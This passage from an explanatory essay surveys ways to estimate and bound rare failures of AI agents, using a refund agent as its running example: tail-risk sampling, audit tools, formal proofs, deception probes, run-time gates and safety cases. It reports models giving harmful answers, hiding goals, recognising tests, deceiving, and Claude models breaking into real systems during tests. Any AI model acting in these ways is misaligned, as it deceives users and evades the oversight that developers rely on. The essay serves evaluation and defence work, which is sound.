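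Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many records of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps half each time and takes 20 rounds to reach the token, the probability is about (1/2)^20, or one in a million. This method was usually more accurate than recombination, which tends to overestimate the probability. A tester who would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger might still prefer recombination.

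*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) goes further by using no sample inputs, but its results are for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

Testers usually care about whole answers rather than single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

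To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity instead of the input. They shifted the activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, sampled from this less safe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The results matched those of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. They also found that rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

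Developers often want to know whether extra training has made a failure rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model that should compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. In 2,000 runs, the model typically makes no mistakes before or after the training, so the developers can't tell whether the training helped.

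The method calculates how the training changed each token's probability, then reverses and exaggerates that change until failures are common. It measures the failure rate under these altered probabilities and extrapolates back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With up to about 1,000 graded runs, the method worked for failure rates as low as one in 100,000.

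Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same runs. It was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes only one form. For longer pieces of code, it was sometimes far off because, as in the example of the two chat windows, the exaggerated model didn't produce every form of the failure.

Both methods need data that a team using a provider's model usually can't get, such as the model's internal activity or its full token probabilities. They also estimate the chance of a bad answer to a given prompt, but an agent's run may contain 40 steps with tool replies in between, and the methods would have to account for those replies too.

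### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

A developer may have no example of the failure and still want to know whether it will appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, start from the fact that each input has its own probability p of producing the bad behaviour. Most inputs have a tiny p, and the danger comes mainly from the few with the largest. The researchers convert each probability into a score:

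ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If one input in n scores at least ψ, then for large n the theory of extreme values suggests a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 complaints makes the refund agent reveal bank details with a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with a probability of 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by a sixth for each further tenfold increase in the number of complaints, to 4.17 and then 3.47. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 complaints is therefore 10^−3.47, or about one in 3,000. The tester can make this forecast without seeing the agent reveal anything, because the model's token probabilities directly give the chance of a particular sentence.

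Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

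A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but a forecast that far off can still distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a billion. The forecasts assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that the ten riskiest test inputs resemble the ones that will matter. The second assumption fails for the agent that always mishandles parcels for customers who have died. A test with 1,000 conversations would almost certainly include no complaints about such parcels, so the line would be fitted to other kinds of complaint.

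*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same kind of forecast to agents and mentions an advantage over importance sampling and methods that work in stages. Those methods deliberately cause many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Anthropic's models have broken into real systems during tests, so this is a practical concern for anyone who searches for harmful actions.

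### Models that audit other models

Testers also use language models to search for failures. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a tool from Anthropic that uses three models, called the auditor, the target and the judge. The auditor receives an instruction, for example to see whether the refund agent will lie to save the shop money. It then invents a situation, plays the customer and makes up all the tools' replies to the target, which is the model under test. After the conversation, the judge reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, though it has the same weaknesses as any other model grader.

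The auditor can adapt to what the target does. If the target refuses to lie about the refund policy, the auditor can mention that the shop is close to bankruptcy and ask again. Like the opponent in the ACAS X tests, the auditor looks for circumstances that make the target fail, but it has no model of how likely they are.

*AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing methods on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, shows the scale of a typical audit. It runs Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times each, giving about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns for every model. The judge scores them for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and an investigating agent can then read the 50 highest-scoring conversations. If a behaviour had an independent 1% chance of appearing in each conversation, there would be a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 318. But a behaviour that needs a situation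 unlike any of the 106 scenarios might never appear.

Developers have also extended Petri to measure how often a behaviour occurs, though only in situations the auditor invents. *Audit tools of the trade* adds that which behaviours an auditor elicits can depend on the background material it is given. Two audits of the same model may produce different results because their auditors were given different material.

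Invented situations also tend to contain contradictions and other signs of a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lists several attempts to fix this. Petri 2.0 makes the scenarios more realistic, and the auditor in a tool called Gram is instructed to observe the target instead of provoking it. The paper's own method starts with the record of a real, harmless coding session, which the auditor then takes over. This gives the target a real history, though everything after the takeover is still invented.

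### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say that this leaves two possibilities: either none was reachable from that starting position, or the search failed to find it. How much an empty search should reassure a tester depends on its power, meaning the probability s that it would have found the failure if there was one. If the tester first thought that the failure existed with probability π, the probability after an empty search is

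π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If π is 50%, an empty search lowers the probability to 9% when the power is 90%, but only to 47% when the power is 10%.

A tester can measure a search's power by planting known faults, as in mutation testing, and counting how many the search finds. *AuditBench* does this for audits by giving models hidden behaviours. For the refund agent, the tester could prepare 20 versions, each with one fault, such as paying a refund without checking who is asking. If the search finds 18 of the 20, its power for faults like these is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%.

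The tester should also check that each planted fault causes failures. In the ACAS Xu environment, Mehta and colleagues' defective agents made fewer errors than the original agent because the defects made them fly faster and farther, so they avoided collisions with the other aircraft. A search could therefore find few failures there without being weak.

The 90% applies only to faults like the planted ones. People plant faults they can think of, and a habit deliberately trained into a model may be easier to trigger than one that arose by accident. If the search has only a 10% chance of finding an accidental habit, finding nothing still leaves a 47% chance that the agent has one. Failures from the agent's own history make a fairer test because nobody planted them. But somebody has already noticed them, so they too are probably easier to find than the failures that remain.

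## Proof, evidence from inside the model, and limits enforced at run time

Sampling and searching both leave most situations untried. For ordinary code, engineers can sometimes cover every situation by reasoning about what the code does. The refund function returns the price p, half of it or nothing. If p isn't negative, all three amounts lie between 0 and p, even after rounding to whole cents, so 0 ≤ r(p, d) ≤ p for every price and day. This argument replaces 366 million tests. It also covers the 1.3 × 10^17 possible returns of two items, because if neither refund exceeds its item's price, their sum can't exceed the sum of the prices.

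### Checking every state of a design

Model checking does something similar for distributed systems. The engineer describes a system by its possible starting states and the steps it can take from any state. The model checker takes every possible step from every starting state, then every possible step from each new state, until it finds no new states. If a state violates a required property, the model checker prints the steps that led to it.

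The two database threads each check for an earlier refund and then record one if they find none. A state consists of how far each thread has got and how many refunds are on record. Only ten states are reachable, and one of them has two refunds. The system reaches it when both threads check before either records. If the designer makes checking and recording a single indivisible step, only four states are reachable and none has two refunds. This proves that the repaired design prevents a double refund when two requests arrive at once, whatever order the threads run in.

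The method can cover so many schedules because many of them pass through the same states. Two threads with 20 steps each have about 138 billion schedules but only 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of positions. But a state also includes the stored data and any messages in transit, so the number of states grows very fast with the number of machines. Engineers therefore usually check a small version, perhaps three machines and a few requests, and assume that a larger one has no new kinds of bug. Testing random schedules can handle bigger systems but gives only a probability of finding each bug.

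*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes Amazon's use of model checking since 2011. Its engineers write their designs in TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed for this purpose. In the design of DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, the model checker found a flaw that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. Brooker (2024), an Amazon engineer, lists database, computing and storage services whose teams were still using TLA+ a decade later.

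Formal specifications don't capture every failure. Amazon's engineers worried about long, severe slowdowns that arise when many parts interact, but *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* says they knew of no feasible way to model them. A model checker also examines only the design, so it can't catch mistakes programmers make when they turn that design into code.

### Proofs that a computer checks

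Ruling out those mistakes requires a proof that the code itself meets a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Engineers write such proofs in a language that lets a small program, the proof checker, verify each step. For seL4, the core of an operating system, experts spent 20 person-years proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C follow the specification for every input.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make proofs much cheaper to produce, because nobody has to trust the author. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

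Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of data to some of a library's functions. The researchers turned each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude proved these statements for 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

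The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them could make libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write data past the end of the memory reserved for it.

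These guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, and they don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call. Most of them rule out only crashes and similar errors, so they wouldn't catch a library that reads the delivery date 03/12 as 12 March instead of 3 December. Claude did prove that the zlib compression code in Linux follows the published standard for its format, but this was possible only because the standard was exact.

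A valid proof can also be about the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus make this point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in it, but their examples are convincing. When researchers asked Claude to describe in TLA+ how the data store etcd implements the Raft protocol, its description essentially reproduced the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by working on the compiled code.

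The specification can be wrong too. One model had to formalise the step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", which is false because the right value is 9 · 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the statement became provable. A proof about refunds would be just as empty if it applied only to items that customers returned before buying them.

### What stands in the way for agents

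A proof about the refund agent would need a specification and a model of the system, and both are missing.

Parts of the shop's policy are easy to specify, such as half the price from day 31 to day 60. For the customer with the broken parcel, the specification would have to define when her account is credible, how hard the agent should look for her earlier report, and when a case is unclear enough to pass to a human. Two experienced employees might disagree about all three. If the shop could write exact rules for these decisions, an ordinary program could apply them, and the shop would need a language model only to read and write the messages.

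A neural network is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about it, but size makes this difficult, and they have done so for small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined networks for the collision-warning system ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 units that output their input or 0, whichever is larger. That gives 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) on/off combinations, but the method can exclude most of them without checking each one. It proved that most of the networks never advise "no action needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

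Other methods calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If every input lies in a known range, a tool can work out a range for each unit's output, layer by layer, and check that the final range contains no unacceptable output. But the ranges tend to be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up with each layer.

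Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to show that no tiny change to a particular picture can alter its label. By comparison, the Qwen3 model that Thinking Machines Lab used to study repeatability has 235 billion weights. Tiny changes are also easier to define for pictures than for text, where adding the word "not" to a complaint should alter the answer.

A tester could instead leave the network out and model only the agent's behaviour, which is the approach of probabilistic model checking. Suppose that after a payment times out, the agent pays again with probability 0.2, looks up the order with probability 0.7 and asks the payment service for news with probability 0.1. Looking up the order prevents a second payment, but the request for news may itself time out and put the agent back where it was. Let x be the highest probability of a double payment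 that any pattern of time-outs can cause. In the worst case every request for news times out, so

x = 0.2 + 0.1x, which gives x = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 22%

One equation covers runs of every length and every behaviour of the network. A model checker solves large systems of such equations, but it needs a complete list of states, the probability of each random step (or a range for it) and an exact property to check.

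An agent's true state is its whole context, because its next choice may depend on any word in it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible contexts of just ten tokens. The calculation above treats all contexts in which a payment has timed out as one state. If the agent pays again with probability 0.4 when the customer is angry, that state has no single probability of a second payment, and the 22% is wrong. The 0.2 would also be an estimate from test runs, with a margin of error. Such a model can show how mistakes at different steps add up, but its result is only as accurate as the estimates and the grouping of contexts.

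### Reading the model's internal activity

Two agents can give identical answers in every test and still behave differently outside the tests. One may have learned the refund policy, while the other has memorised the answers to the test conversations. An agent could also have learned to behave well only when it recognises a test. We can't tell these agents apart from their test answers alone, but we might be able to by examining their internal activity.

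The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. While a model processes a token, its internal activity at any one layer is a list of several thousand numbers, h. A probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high on examples with some property, such as deception, and low on examples without it.

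Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The training examples were simple, such as the model following an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They then tried the probes in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

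Those are good rates, but they would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose the refund agent deceives the customer in 100 of 100,000 conversations. The probe would flag at least 95 of these and about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The shop's staff could still find nearly all the deception by reading about 1,100 conversations instead of all 100,000. The researchers considered the probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough as a robust defence.

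Internal evidence may also help people who investigate a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed.

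The main objection to these tools is that they need to be tested themselves, on examples with known answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have suitable examples of deception. A model instructed to lie may not resemble one that lies for its own reasons. A probe could also have learned to recognise text about deception, in which case it would flag a customer's complaint about a dishonest courier. The 95% figure still has value, but only for deception like that in the examples, just as a search's measured power applies only to faults like the planted ones. For now, a flag from a probe is a good reason to read a conversation, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

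### Limits that ordinary code enforces

The shop can limit what the agent does without understanding the model. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted computer account. The shop should therefore enforce some rules through permissions and checks outside the agent, which the agent can't waive, and not just through its instructions.

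For the refund agent, the check could be a small program, which we can call the gate, between the agent and the payment service. Suppose the shop allows refunds of €2,000 a day. The gate records the total S that it has approved since midnight. When the agent asks to pay an amount x, the gate does this:

1. If S + x is at most €2,000, add x to S and send the payment.
2. Otherwise refuse and leave S as it is.

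S starts each day at 0, and neither step can raise it above €2,000. The total therefore stays within the cap after any sequence of requests, so the proof holds for any model, prompt or customer.

It does depend on some details of the gate:

- All refunds have to go through it.
- It must reject negative amounts. Otherwise an agent could "pay" −€500, which lowers S, and then pay out €2,500.
- Checking and adding must be one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass, like the two database threads.
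- A payment must still count if its confirmation times out, since the money may have gone out.

These are properties of ordinary code, so testers can check them with all the methods that work for the refund function and the database.

The proof leaves the quality of each decision completely open. The agent could pay €40 to 50 customers who deserve nothing, every day, and lose the shop €730,000 a year without exceeding the cap. It could also refuse every refund. After Christmas, the cap might even stop refunds that customers are entitled to. Other limits are equally narrow:

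| Limit | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order | No money goes to a stranger's card | The customer gets the wrong amount |
| Refunds for an item never exceed its price | Nobody gets €120 back for an €80 item | A customer gets two half refunds of €40 |
| Payments wait 24 hours before they go out | Staff can cancel a refund on the day | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
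| The agent has no access to bank details | It can't look them up and reveal them | A customer writes them in the chat, and the agent repeats them elsewhere |

The last limit is particularly valuable because tests can hardly rule out very rare leaks. If the agent cannot obtain bank details, the shop needs to test only the permissions and the few remaining routes. The 24-hour wait helps only with reversible actions, which include payments but not the publication of private data.

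Some rules require a check that looks ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a check, called a shield. From a rule and a simplified model of the environment, a program works out which actions always leave a way to keep the rule, and the shield blocks the others. Suppose the shop also promises to pay every approved refund on the same day. If €200 of the daily cap remains and the agent approves a refund of €300, no rule has been broken yet, but by midnight the shop must either exceed its cap or break its promise. A shield would block the approval, while a check on payments alone would come too late. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model is right. If human staff draw on the same €2,000 and the model doesn't include their spending, the shield may allow a refund that the shop can no longer pay.

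Instructions can forbid an action that the configuration still allows. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems were possible because only the instructions ruled out internet access. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment could have revealed this. Finding the damage afterwards was much harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search through about 141,000 transcripts that overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The next search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no further incidents as severe as the four.

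### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine several kinds of evidence that would be too weak separately. Suppose the shop wants to show that wrong refunds will cost it less than €40,000 a year. It pays out about €500,000 in refunds a year, and tests indicate that at most 4% of that, or €20,000, is paid out wrongly. The tests can't rule out that the agent suddenly gets worse, for instance after an update. But staff check a sample of refunds every week, and the cap limits the loss between checks to €14,000. Even with one such week a year, the total would be at most €34,000.

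The argument fails if its parts share a flaw. Suppose one employee wrote the agent's instructions, the expected answers for the tests and the checklist for the staff, and mistakenly believed that customers still get half the price back on day 61. The agent would then overpay, its tests would pass and the staff would find nothing wrong in their weekly checks. The cap would still limit the loss, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the policy. Using one language model as the agent, the simulated customer and the grader creates a similar risk.

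Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a much larger argument of this kind. One section concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It rests on eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm secretly.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
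- If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. If it is misaligned in general, they are only "somewhat likely" to do so.

The evidence for the second claim comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the actual training and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could affect several claims at once, because a model that recognises tests might seem less able to do harm and better behaved than it is.

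*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, says the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also reports a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A safety case that relied on that classifier would have been wrong for those eleven months, however well the classifier had done in tests.

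### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

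Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

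If the conclusion that risk is low depends on models' limited abilities, it gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay as good as they were. METR's measurements show that these abilities are growing rapidly.

METR's verdicts on another section, about the risk that AI automates research, were similarly divided. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February version, which relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. For the August version, METR had much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's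 Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that reviewing such arguments is currently the best use of outside experts. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would prefer investigators to produce new evidence themselves and publish enough of it for outsiders to form their own view. This matters for the October review, where the doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are based partly on examples the public can't see.
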